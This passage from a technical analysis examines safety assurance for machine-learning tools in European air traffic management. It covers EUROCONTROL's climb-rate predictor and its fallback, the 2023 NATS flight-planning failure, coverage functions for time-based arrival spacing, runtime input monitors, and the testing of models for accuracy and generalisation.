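The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must be true, so designers may use the system only where the two overlap. BADA can handle nearly every flight, so the monitors determine where the climb-rate predictor can be used. On a strict reading, this excludes any flight on which the predictor could make a serious error that no check would find. A designer could reply that the standard also allows monitoring of the larger system, and that a control centre would notice an aircraft lagging behind its forecast. But the Network Manager would then be relying on a safeguard that Krastev deliberately gave no weight.

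Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the model's own outputs, which Simplex designs normally prohibit, and derive conditions under which this stays safe. Another kind of monitor checks the conditions of use instead of the model's output. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, take this approach with future air taxis in mind. General designs are also of limited help because engineers have to devise the switching rule for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out.

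Nagarajan and colleagues also require the monitor and backup to meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If they do, the ASTM standard lets a designer use a complex function that has not gone through normal aerospace development, though ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design. EASA's rule against lowering the assurance level inside a machine-learning component appears to prevent this approach in Europe for now.

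A backup that is safe in general can also be unsafe in the situation where it takes over. In the headwind example, the arrival-spacing tool would keep the aircraft 103 seconds apart, or about 3.1 nautical miles at 110 knots. If the tool fails and the controller goes back to the 4-mile table, the pair is already almost 0.9 miles closer than the table allows. Flying 20 knots slower than the leader, the second aircraft would need about two and a half minutes to open that gap, and it may land before then. The pair may still be safe, since the wind that justified the shorter distance has not changed. The designer could therefore keep the last valid distance for aircraft already on final approach and apply the table to those behind them. Without such a rule, the controller might have to send one aircraft, or perhaps several at once, around for another approach.

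### What the climb-rate fallback survives

In its account of the climb-rate predictor, EASA states that the older calculation would keep the service running, at lower performance, if the model received inputs it could not handle. It concludes that these measures "ensure resilience at system level". The design supports this conclusion for wrong predictions that software can detect, but not for crashes, because the model and its fallback are not independent.

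Curtain and the neural network share what EASA calls the profiler process. When several copies of it run, a fixed rule spreads the load by assigning each flight to one copy, and no other copy manages that flight. The virtual machines run on a cluster of six physical servers, which should help if a server breaks, but not if a particular input crashes the library, because every copy contains the same library.

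The model and the fallback also share an address space, so code in one can write to the other's memory. The library's interface is in C, which does not stop a faulty function from writing past the end of its own data. Such an error could corrupt the values that Curtain uses for the BADA calculation, and the fallback would then return wrong rates with no sign of a fault.

| Failure | Does BADA take over? |
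|---|---|
| The library returns an error code | Yes |
| The rate is outside the accepted limits | Yes |
| The aircraft type or airport is unknown | Only if the library reports it instead of substituting a value |
| The rate is plausible but wrong | No, because nothing triggers the switch |
| The flight plan gives the wrong aircraft type | Even if it does, BADA uses the same wrong type |
| The library is slow | Only if Curtain can stop waiting |
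| The library never returns | Only if something outside the call can end it |
| The server runs out of memory | Doubtful, because BADA needs memory too |
| The library overwrites Curtain's data | Perhaps, but the fallback may be damaged |
| The library crashes | No, because the process stops |

EUROCONTROL justifies the shared process as a way to avoid network delay, but this only rules out a remote server. A separate process on the same machine could exchange inputs and rates with Curtain through shared memory, without a network. It would add some delay and still compete with Curtain for the processors, though the operating system could cap its use of them. If the library crashed in that process, Curtain would lose the model but keep BADA.

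An easier change would be to switch the model off when restarting the profiler process after any crash. The service would stop briefly and then resume on BADA. Either way, engineers would have to deal with the input that caused the crash. Handling such an input was the central problem in a British failure that involved no machine learning.

### The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control, lost its automatic processing of flight plans at 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, one of the busiest days of the year. An independent panel appointed by the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), explained the cause in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

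The software takes each plan from EUROCONTROL and extracts the part of the route in UK airspace. That morning it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, to which EUROCONTROL's system had added waypoints, as it normally does. The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It correctly rejected two candidates that EUROCONTROL had added. It accepted the next, DVL, the code for Deauville in France, because the original plan also contained a DVL, which was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

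The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software detected that this was not credible, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode to keep bad data from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and did the same, so both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. They were in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they failed from a common cause because they ran the same software.

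NATS had specified how to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer left that logic out of the code. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 before a combination of circumstances exposed the gap. This history is a reason for caution about Krastev's third assumption, that the BADA calculation can be trusted because it has worked for years.

Restarting did not help because the messaging system removed a plan from its queue only after the software had finished processing it. Each time engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived and stopped the system again. The engineers did not call the manufacturer until more than four hours into the incident. The manufacturer estimates that within 30 minutes it then found a solution, which was to move the plan into a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

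Until then, the service ran on up to four hours of stored flight data, which grew less accurate as flights changed, and on manual entry at seven terminals. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical busy rate of 700 to 800. NATS limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and lowered the limit to 30 by 13:00. The CAA's panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting from the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The fallback worked by the definitions used for safety, but it kept very little of the service going.

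A larger manual fallback would not have been practical. NATS estimated that matching 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 more staff around the clock for the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year, and would lead to more typing errors. The panel accepted this but was less satisfied with the software design. It thought the system should have set the bad flight plan aside and carried on.

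NATS maintains that the primary system "had not failed, but had acted as programmed". It told the panel that the software could not determine whether one plan or many had a problem, and the manufacturer added that losing a plan could corrupt later updates to the same flight. A counter could address the first difficulty by letting the software set aside one bad plan and raise an alarm, then stop only if several more followed. The software could address the second by holding back every later message about that flight until someone had checked it. The manufacturer agreed in discussion that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary.

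EUROCONTROL's design is better in one respect, because BADA calculates climb rates by a different method and would not repeat an error in the neural network's code. But it could still fall into the same loop if one flight's data crashed the library and the restarted process read the same message again. To prevent this, the software could record which flight it is working on before each call to the model. After a crash, it would use BADA for that flight, and after a second crash on a different flight, it would switch the model off for all flights.

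## Deciding for which traffic the model may be used

The checks on the climb-rate predictor examine each prediction as it arrives, so they miss wrong rates that look normal. For its arrival-spacing tool, EUROCONTROL also uses test data beforehand to determine which traffic the learned models handle well enough. The tool uses a simpler calculation for all other traffic.

EUROCONTROL's COAST (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool) service trains the models separately for each airport on that airport's flights and weather. Having to retrain the models for each airport remains a constraint, according to *AI for the Aviation Network* (Cramet, 2024). The advantage is that the test data come from the runways where controllers will use the tool.

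### From distance to time

An aircraft leaves two spinning columns of air behind it, called its wake, which can roll another aircraft that follows too closely. Controllers therefore keep a minimum distance that depends on both aircraft. Cappellazzo's *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* describes a scheme in which an Airbus A320 must stay at least 5 nautical miles behind an A380, but only 3.5 behind an A330.

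Keeping aircraft a fixed distance apart reduces the landing rate in a headwind, so time-based separation fixes the time between them and lets the distance vary. *Validation of the Time Based Separation concept at London Heathrow Airport* (Morris, Peters and Choroba, 2013) reports that a 90-second gap at Heathrow is 4.0 nautical miles in a 5-knot headwind and 3.5 in a 25-knot headwind. It also reports that, under distance rules, a 20-knot headwind reduces Heathrow's roughly 40 landings an hour by up to four.

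The first of the tool's two on-screen markers shows this distance, which EASA calls the final target distance. If the follower is exactly on this marker when the leader reaches the runway, the pair should meet every separation rule. The second marker shows the initial target distance, which allows for the leader slowing down.

Time-based separation does not require machine learning. Morris and colleagues calculated the distance from a single reference speed of 160 knots for all aircraft, and accepted that actual speeds would vary around it as they always had. Cappellazzo reports that Heathrow, Amsterdam and Gatwick already use time-based separation. COAST's models predict how each following aircraft will fly, so the tool can use smaller margins for aircraft that behave predictably. COAST's developers expect up to 5% more landings at busy times in light wind, and a larger gain in strong wind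 (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*). The 5% figure is for the spacing tool and COAST together, so machine learning accounts for only part of it.

### Two models and three targets

COAST's first model predicts *time to fly*, the number of seconds the follower will need to reach the runway from a given distance. It is a set of linear regressions, one for each distance. If they predict the average time accurately, roughly half of followers will fly faster than predicted and end up too close to the aircraft ahead.

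The second model therefore predicts a *buffer* to add to the distance. It is trained on the first model's errors and estimates the extra distance that would have been enough in 99% of similar cases, so that only 1% of pairs end up too close. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small trees, each of which corrects the ones before it. The buffer can be small for an aircraft type that always flies the approach at the same speed, and larger for one whose speed varies with its load.

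EASA's example has nine safety criteria, which together mean that the new operation must be "as safe as before". Five concern wake encounters, three concern mid-air collisions and one concerns conflicts on the runway. Wake encounters are too rare and too hard to measure for engineers to count them for each group of flights, so they use the time between aircraft as a proxy. From local recordings in light wind, they find the median, the 10th percentile and the 1st percentile of the time gaps that the old distance rules produced for each aircraft type. With followers exactly on the marker, in any wind, COAST must then meet three targets:

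- at most 50% of pairs have a gap below the reference median;
- at most 10% have a gap below the reference 10th percentile;
- at most 1% have a gap below the reference 1st percentile.

Suppose the reference values for one aircraft type are 100, 94 and 88 seconds. Out of 1,000 pairs, at most 500 may be less than 100 seconds apart, at most 100 less than 94, and at most ten less than 88. A target for the median alone would allow up to 500 pairs to have very short gaps.

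The proxy depends on the physical assumption that a wake is no more dangerous after 90 seconds in a headwind than after 90 seconds in light wind. The Heathrow project used lasers to measure wakes near the ground between October 2008 and December 2010.

EASA expects the tool to need software assurance level 3. This is one level stricter than the climb-rate predictor's and the strictest that EASA's guidance initially allows for this kind of model. The local air navigation service provider still has to confirm the level in its own safety assessment.

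### How coverage functions work

COAST's developers don't have enough data to show that the models are safe for every combination of aircraft, wind and runway. They use *coverage functions* to find the traffic for which they can show it:

1. They set aside recorded pairs that nobody used to train the models.
2. They calculate the marker for each pair, and then the time gap that would have resulted if the follower had been exactly on it.
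3. They divide the pairs into subsets by surface wind, runway, the follower's aircraft type and the follower's airline. One further division combines the wake minimum, the leader's time on the runway, the follower's wake category and the headwind.
4. In each subset, they count the pairs that fall below each reference value.
5. They accept the subset as covered if the error rate is below the target and the upper end of its confidence interval is too, with a small tolerance on both.

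De Petris and colleagues give the rule in general form. If *f(x)* is the prediction for a pair *x*, *b(x)* is the buffer and *y* is the value actually needed, then a subset *S* is covered when

P( f(x) + b(x) < y, given that x is in S ) < α

where α is the target error rate. In operation, a *strategy selector* looks up the results for each new pair. One failure is enough to rule out the learned models, so a common aircraft type on a covered runway still gets the other calculation if its airline has failed.

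That other calculation takes the average airspeed of the aircraft type in similar wind and applies the expected headwind. If the type is too rare to have an average, it uses the worst case from the type's wake category. The buffers are deliberately large. The resulting gap is longer than the learned models would give, but usually still time-based. If the follower's type has no defined time-based minimum, the tool uses the ordinary distance.

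Requiring each aircraft type to pass on test pairs is a good defence against unfamiliar types. A type with no test pairs cannot pass, so the tool doesn't have to detect anything unusual about it. By contrast, a monitor for unusual inputs accepts any that it fails to detect.

Coverage functions also help put into practice a distinction in EASA's guidance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system must work, and "operational design domain" for those in which the machine-learning component must work. The car industry uses the second term for the whole system. The spacing tool must provide a distance for every pair, so its operational domain includes all arrivals. The learned models have a smaller domain, which De Petris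 and colleagues define from data using the coverage functions. Outside that domain, the tool uses the conservative calculation.

### How much evidence a subset needs

EASA specifies neither the confidence level nor the size of the tolerance, and both strongly affect the result. A common choice would be a one-sided 95% bound, which is the highest true error rate that would produce a result at least this good 5% of the time. If there are no exceedances in *n* pairs, the bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Meeting a 1% target therefore takes at least 299 pairs with no exceedances.

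| Pairs below the 1st-percentile value | Pairs tested | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result with no tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 0.997% | Pass |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.91% | Pass |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.05% | Fail |

The test will reject many subsets whose true error rate is within the limit. If the model's true error rate for an aircraft type is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, that type has only a 44% chance of passing with 1,000 pairs and a 22% chance with 299.

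The bound also conflicts with the way the buffer model learns. A buffer model that works perfectly will put exactly 1% of pairs below the limit. A subset with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, however much data the engineers collect. EASA justifies the tolerance as a way to avoid too sharp a cut-off, but without the tolerance a well-calibrated model would hardly ever qualify. The tool has some extra margin because it uses the largest of the three wake distances, which pushes the error rates below their targets.

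The tolerance can easily become too generous. If it raises the limit for the upper bound from 1% to 1.5%, the test allows up to eight exceedances in 1,000 pairs instead of four. An authority should therefore ask for the tolerance and the reason for it before looking at the list of covered aircraft types.

Some bad subsets will pass by chance. If 100 subsets of 299 pairs each have a true exceedance rate exactly at the 1% limit, about five of them will show no exceedances and pass. An airport might test dozens of airlines and aircraft types, so a few are likely to pass by chance if many are near the limit. A second test on fresh data can find them, which is one reason De Petris and colleagues keep a separate dataset for final verification.

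Ideally, each of the two models, the coverage functions and the final test would have its own dataset. COAST uses three datasets because both models learn from the same data. If the time-to-fly model has partly memorised those flights, its errors on them will be smaller than on new flights, and the buffer model will learn buffers that are too small. The coverage functions should detect this, but they would then reject more traffic.

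The calculation also assumes that pairs are independent, but consecutive arrivals are not, because an error in the wind measurement can affect every pair for an hour. Suppose the 299 pairs come in groups of ten from the same day, and the errors within a day have a correlation of 0.2. They then carry about as much information as 107 independent pairs, because 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and 299 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 107. With no exceedances, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 2.8%. Engineers can allow for this by resampling whole days of traffic, rather than individual pairs, when they calculate the bound.

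### Combinations that nobody tested

COAST tests aircraft type and airline separately, which De Petris and colleagues admit relies on a strong and usually unrealistic assumption that the two are independent. In their example, an airline flies a common type that the model predicts well and a rare type that it predicts badly. The rare type's errors can make the whole airline fail the test, and the common type then needlessly loses the benefit of the model.

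That mistake only reduces capacity, but the opposite one is more dangerous. Suppose an airline has 54 exceedances in 10,000 test pairs, a rate of 0.54%, which is well below the 1% target. One aircraft type accounts for 300 of those pairs and 15 of the exceedances, so the error rate for that combination of airline and type is 5%, five times the target. If other airlines fly the same type more predictably, the type passes as well, and the selector uses the learned models for a combination on which they perform badly.

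Testing every combination would solve this, but it would take too much data. Five wind bands, two runways, 30 aircraft types and 40 airlines give 12,000 combinations. Testing each with 299 pairs would take about 3.6 million pairs, which is more than 14 years of traffic at an airport with 250,000 arrivals a year, even if the traffic were spread evenly across the combinations.

Engineers could instead look for combinations that are clearly bad, which takes much less data than proving that one is good. If the true rate were 1%, three or more exceedances in 30 pairs would happen only about one time in 300. Engineers could exclude any combination with a result like that, even if its airline and aircraft type both pass. A few of these exclusions would be false alarms, which would reduce capacity somewhat.

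Coverage can also go out of date. If an airline tells its pilots to fly the approach faster, the airline's old pass stands until somebody repeats the test. The provider therefore has to keep checking after approval.

### One pair from prediction to marker

The final step combines the predictions with several fixed rules. The numbers in this example are invented. The distance rule requires 4.0 nautical miles, the minimum radar separation is 2.5, and the strategy selector has allowed the learned models. In light wind, the follower would cover a mile in 25 seconds. Today the headwind is strong, and the time-to-fly model correctly predicts 30 seconds, or 120 knots over the ground.

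| Rule | Time needed | Distance at 30 seconds per mile | Buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake, median | 100 s | 3.33 | 0.05 | 3.38 |
| Wake, 10th percentile | 94 s | 3.13 | 0.22 | 3.35 |
| Wake, 1st percentile | 88 s | 2.93 | 0.52 | 3.45 |
| Leader's time on the runway | 50 s | 1.67 | 0.40 | 2.07 |

The tool takes the largest of the three wake distances, but never more than the ordinary distance rule:

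wake distance = min(4.00, max(3.38, 3.35, 3.45)) = 3.45

It then takes the largest of the radar minimum, the wake distance and the runway distance:

marker = max(2.50, 3.45, 2.07) = 3.45 nautical miles

The follower will be about 104 seconds behind the leader, compared with 120 under the distance rule. If every pair were like this one, the runway could take almost 35 landings an hour instead of 30.

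If the models wrongly give a wake distance of 6 miles, the cap reduces it to 4.0 miles, and the controller uses the same gap as before time-based separation. Errors in this direction reduce capacity but are otherwise harmless.

The cap does not protect against errors in the other direction, because it only limits distances above 4.0 miles. Suppose the time-to-fly model predicts 40 seconds per mile, as if the follower were flying at 90 knots, and the buffers stay the same. The three wake distances shrink to 2.55, 2.57 and 2.72 miles, and the marker moves to 2.72. The follower really takes 30 seconds per mile, so it will be only 82 seconds behind the leader, although at most 1% of pairs should be less than 88 seconds apart.

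Only the radar minimum and the runway distance can stop a marker that is too short, and neither is designed to protect against wakes. Even at the radar minimum of 2.5 miles, the gap in this example would be 75 seconds. The tool calculates the runway distance from the same time-to-fly prediction as the wake distance, which weakens it as a safeguard because one error shortens both. In the example, the runway distance falls from 2.07 to 1.65 miles. The radar minimum is the only limit that doesn't depend on the models, but Cappellazzo notes that airports may use 2.5 miles only if landing aircraft leave the runway within 50 seconds on average.

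COAST's requirements include comparing the learned results with those of a physics-based model and investigating the largest differences. But the criterion for agreement in EASA's text is still a placeholder, "the real criteria should be defined here". The comparison is made during testing, so it doesn't protect an individual pair in operation. A designer could turn the comparison into a runtime check. In the example, a simple calculation from the measured headwind gives 100 ÷ 30 = 3.33 miles. If the tool rejected any marker more than 0.4 miles shorter than that, it would accept 3.45 and reject 2.72. The check would still fail if the wind measurement was wrong, because both calculations use it.

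In a tailwind, the cap can shorten the time between aircraft. If the follower covers a mile in 22.5 seconds, a gap of 100 seconds requires 4.4 miles, but the cap limits it to 4.0 miles, or 90 seconds. This is only as safe as the old rule. Morris and colleagues let the distance grow beyond the old minimum in such conditions, because pilots report most wake encounters in light winds and tailwinds.

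### Other ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

Coverage functions suit COAST because a few named categories explain much of how an aircraft flies its approach. Other models take whole images or dozens of continuous inputs, which nobody can divide into subsets of 299 examples. For those models, designers usually compare each new input with the training data and reject it if it looks too different.

The simplest method is to set a range for each input. Suppose the training data include small jets in headwinds of up to 20 knots and large jets in headwinds of up to 40. Separate ranges for weight and wind would also accept a small jet in a 40-knot headwind, although the training data include none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) highlights such regions, which are inside the stated domain but have too little or faulty training data. A tighter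 boundary around all the recorded points, called a convex hull, excludes some of these regions but can still enclose large empty areas between groups of points.

A team at the German Aerospace Center proposes a more flexible boundary (Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). They place a bell-shaped curve on each recorded condition, with a value of 1 at that point that falls towards 0 further away. For a new input *x*, they combine the values α₁, α₂ and so on from all the curves:

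α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N)

If two nearby points give 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give almost nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The input is inside the domain if the result exceeds a threshold.

Christensen and colleagues set the threshold from held-out data. With 999 held-out conditions and a 1% limit on false exclusions, they would choose the tenth-lowest value. A new condition from the same distribution then has at most a 1% chance of falling below the threshold. This limits how often the method wrongly rejects familiar conditions, which matters for capacity, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. To exclude unfamiliar conditions, the team shrinks the curves until every known example from outside the domain is excluded, which helps only with the kinds of condition that somebody has thought of.

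The method also measures whether a condition is familiar, not whether the model is accurate in it. It merges repeated observations of the same condition, so a single flight in a rare wind can add that wind to the domain. COAST would require at least 299 pairs and an assessment of the model's performance on them.

In another project, EUROCONTROL uses a learned model to predict when controllers can safely reduce the wake separation minimum. A second learned model tests for familiarity by judging whether the first had enough training data in similar wind. If it did not, the tool keeps the ordinary minimum. Engineers must therefore verify two models. To avoid this, Christensen and colleagues do not use neural detectors, which would need their own stated domain.

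Recent results on landing images show how far such monitors still have to go. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to find the runway in pictures from an approaching aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen before, with three monitors:

- An *operating-conditions* monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the stated limits for a landing approach.
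- An *input* monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with the training images.
- A *model* monitor compared values inside the network with those it had produced when it was right.

By a strict measure, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The percentages below follow from Dario and colleagues' results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
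|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together catch about half the errors. However, the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors. On this test, the first two monitors were barely better than chance, while the model monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would.

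The input monitor was much more useful when the team deliberately spoiled the images. With moderate random noise, the network was wrong on 60% of images and the monitor rejected every one. But with moderate frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of the images. The monitor can detect only camera faults that change the properties it measures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

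A spacing tool could tolerate far more false alarms than a landing system, because it has a good fallback. If a monitor wrongly sent 30% of pairs back to the distance rule in the headwind example, the average gap would grow from about 104 to 108 seconds, and the runway would lose between one and two landings an hour. That loss may be acceptable if the monitor finds real errors, but not if it does little better than chance. Engineers should therefore compare a monitor with random rejection on their own traffic before adding it. Even a good monitor should be allowed only to withdraw pairs from the learned models, never to admit a pair that has failed the coverage test.

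## Verifying the model's accuracy, generalisation and robustness

Coverage functions depend on test results, so someone first has to test the model well. The usual measure of thorough software testing, how much of the code the tests have run, is little help for a neural network. In ordinary software, a line that has never run could hide a mistake. But a neural network performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% code coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testing EUROCONTROL's climb-rate predictor on one flight would therefore achieve full code coverage.

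EASA expects *learning assurance*, a set of planned and systematic actions that cover the data and training as well as the code. These actions must provide adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be sufficiently robust.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. For machine learning, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean stretched it into a W, because engineers verify the model twice, once as trained and once as installed. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe these steps:

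1. Set the requirements for the component.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the candidate models, the performance measures and the training software.
4. Train the candidates and compare them on the validation set.
5. Evaluate the chosen model on the test set.
6. Convert it to run on the operational hardware and software.
7. Verify the speed, memory use and accuracy of the converted model.
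8. Check independently that the data met their requirements and that the developers used them correctly.
9. Verify that the component meets the requirements from step 1.

EASA also commissioned the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) project to find practical ways of doing this. Its budget was €1.475 million over two years, according to slides by EASA (2024). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested methods on three applications: speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage to aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues summarise the results in *MLEAP*.

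### Checking the data

EUROCONTROL trained its predictor on almost every flight in the Network Manager's area from 1 January 2018 to 30 September 2020. The engineers had to calculate the correct answers from recorded flight profiles. If an aircraft was at 10,000 feet at noon and at 14,000 feet two minutes later, they assumed that it climbed at a steady 2,000 feet a minute and passed 12,000 feet at one minute past noon.

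The calculated rates were noisy, so the engineers replaced each with an average over five neighbouring values, which also blurs real changes. If an aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute for three values and then levels off for two, the middle value becomes 1,200. A model that predicts 1,200 there gets a perfect score, although the aircraft was climbing at 2,000. The effect on a whole climb is probably small, but it is largest where aircraft level off, which is often where controllers have intervened.

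The engineers also removed flights with several climbs and descents, which EASA describes as polluting the quality of the model. The Network Manager still has to forecast such flights, which an airline might plan to pass underneath a congested sector, for example. Excluding them from training may be sensible, but the predictor's error on them is unknown because they were also excluded from the test set. EUROCONTROL could test the predictor on them separately, or have Curtain always use BADA for them.

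Removing the roughly 400,000 samples with the highest climb rates has a different problem. Nobody knows in advance how fast an aircraft will climb, so Curtain cannot exclude such cases in operation.

EASA judges the data complete because of the length of the period covered and because thousands of people use the database every day, and representative because of its geographical coverage. Neither argument is strong, because a reliable and popular database can still contain very few flights by a rare aircraft type in winter. A count of flights by aircraft type, airport and season, compared with the operational design domain, would be better evidence.

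No tool can yet replace that kind of comparison. Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. Experts had to interpret all the results. The project also tried two ways to compensate for the collision-avoidance model's unbalanced training data, and neither clearly improved its performance on new cases.

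### How independent is the test set?

EUROCONTROL had about 370 million samples after cleaning the data. The engineers set aside a random 5% for testing and 20% of the rest for validation, which leaves about 281 million for training. EASA reports a test set of 25 million samples, but 5% of 370 million is 18.5 million. Either test set would be large enough for a precise average.

How the engineers drew the samples matters more. Each sample covers a single band of altitude, so one flight supplies many of them. EASA does not say whether the engineers put all the samples from a flight in the same set. If they drew samples individually, almost every test sample had neighbours from the same flight in the training set. The network's inputs include both airports, the day of the year and the aircraft's registration, which together come close to identifying the flight. The network could then score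 well by reproducing how that flight climbed in the bands just above and below, which it cannot do for future flights.

The size of the network limits this effect. With six hidden layers of 64 to 512 neurons, it has about 500,000 adjustable parameters, far too few to memorise 281 million samples. Measuring how much the network gained from the effect would require dividing the data differently, either by whole flights or, better still, by date, for example by training on flights up to June and testing on those from July onwards.

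EASA also wants developers to give *generalisation bounds*, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can be on new data. Suppose engineers count a prediction as bad if it is off by more than 500 feet a minute. If they test a finished model on *n* independent samples, then with 95% confidence:

true rate of bad predictions ≤ rate in the test + √( ln 20 / 2n )

For 18.5 million samples, the last term is only 0.03 percentage points. A bound based on the training data is much weaker, because training selected the model to fit those data. The bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced. If each of the 500,000 or so parameters is a 32-bit number, there are about 2 to the power of 16.2 million possible models, and the simplest bound becomes:

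true rate of bad predictions ≤ rate in training + √( (16.2 million × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n )

With 281 million independent samples, the last term is 14 percentage points. If ten samples from one flight carry only as much information as one independent sample, the term rises to 45 points. A predictor that was bad 1% of the time in training could then be bad 46% of the time in service and still satisfy the formula.

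Belkacem and colleagues applied several more refined bounds to the aviation cases and found a similar pattern. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size and inconclusive for deep ones. A good test set is therefore much stronger evidence than a training bound. However, both formulas assume that future flights come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which cannot be established with any amount of data from 2018 to 2020.

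### Results by subgroup and by requirement

EASA publishes plots of predicted against observed climb rates for the whole test set and reports that the spread is much smaller with the neural network than with BADA. It gives no separate results for aircraft types, airports or seasons.

Without separate results for each aircraft type, an overall gain of about 5% could hide a large loss on a few types. If BADA's average error is 200 feet a minute on every type, a network with an error of 185 on 98% of flights and 400 on the rest still lowers the average error by about 5%. COAST already requires separate results for wake categories, winds and common aircraft types, and EUROCONTROL could do the same here. Rare types would still be a problem, because a type that supplies one sample in 100,000 has only about 185 samples in the test set.

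The engineers also relied on averages to choose the inputs. They started with about 40 and measured each one's importance by shuffling its values between flights and recording how much worse the predictions became. The altitude band ranked first and BADA's climb rate second. The engineers had calculated the wind speed and direction relative to the aircraft, but no weather input is among the 20 most important that EASA lists or in the final ten. An input that matters greatly on a few stormy days and hardly on the others will get a low average score. Before dropping the wind, the engineers should have repeated the measurement on windy days alone.

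Testers also need requirements that a model can clearly pass or fail. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects developers to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Developers must then show that the deployed system meets them. For the climb-rate predictor, one requirement might be that, for every aircraft type with at least 1,000 test flights, the average error is no larger than BADA's and at most 1% of predictions are off by more than 500 feet a minute. The system would keep using BADA for any aircraft type where the predictor failed this requirement or there were too few test flights.

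### Checking the deployed version

EUROCONTROL trained the network with Python software in the cloud, but the operational version runs in a C library that an older program calls. The parameters are the same, but the outputs can differ because of rounding, a different software version or two inputs in the wrong order.

Outdated scaling statistics are another possible cause. Suppose BADA's climb rates averaged 1,500 feet a minute in training, with a standard deviation of 500. The software subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so a rate of 2,000 becomes 1.0. If the deployed version uses 1,600 as the average, the same rate becomes 0.8, and the network processes it as if it were 1,900 without any error message appearing.

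The most direct test is to run the whole test set through both the trained and the deployed model and examine the largest differences as well as the average. At the required 100 predictions a second, 18.5 million samples would take about two days. Cima and colleagues add checks of execution time and memory use. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to test the assembled software to confirm that the two models match, because testing its pieces separately cannot confirm this.

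### Replaying past traffic

Better predictions of one quantity do not always produce better trajectories. In *Prediction of Aircraft Take-off Weight using Machine Learning*, Gheorghe (2024) trained models on 80% of a set of flights at Amsterdam Schiphol and tested them on the other 20%, using only the flight plan and the airport weather forecast as inputs. The best model had an average error of 1.71% on the training flights and 2.17% on the test flights. The test error is equivalent to about 1.5 tonnes for a 70-tonne aircraft.

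Gheorghe then tested the model on flights from Paris Charles de Gaulle and Charleroi. The kind of airport made little difference, but the mix of aircraft and airlines in the training data did, so a random test set from Schiphol could not have revealed the whole problem. More accurate weights alone did not improve the predicted trajectories. Gheorghe concluded that other factors needed study, especially aircraft speed.

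EUROCONTROL therefore also tested the climb-rate predictor's effect across the air traffic network. Its engineers used PREQUAL ("Prediction Quality"), a set of tools that can replay past traffic. They replayed three days with the older method and again with the neural network.

| Day replayed | In the training period? | Average, older method | Average, neural network | Reduction in average | Reduction in maximum |
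|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | Yes | 544,428 | 514,225 | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | Yes | 283,051 | 265,889 | 6.06% | 10.98% |
| 18 December 2020 | No | 285,194 | 272,071 | 4.60% | 8.48% |

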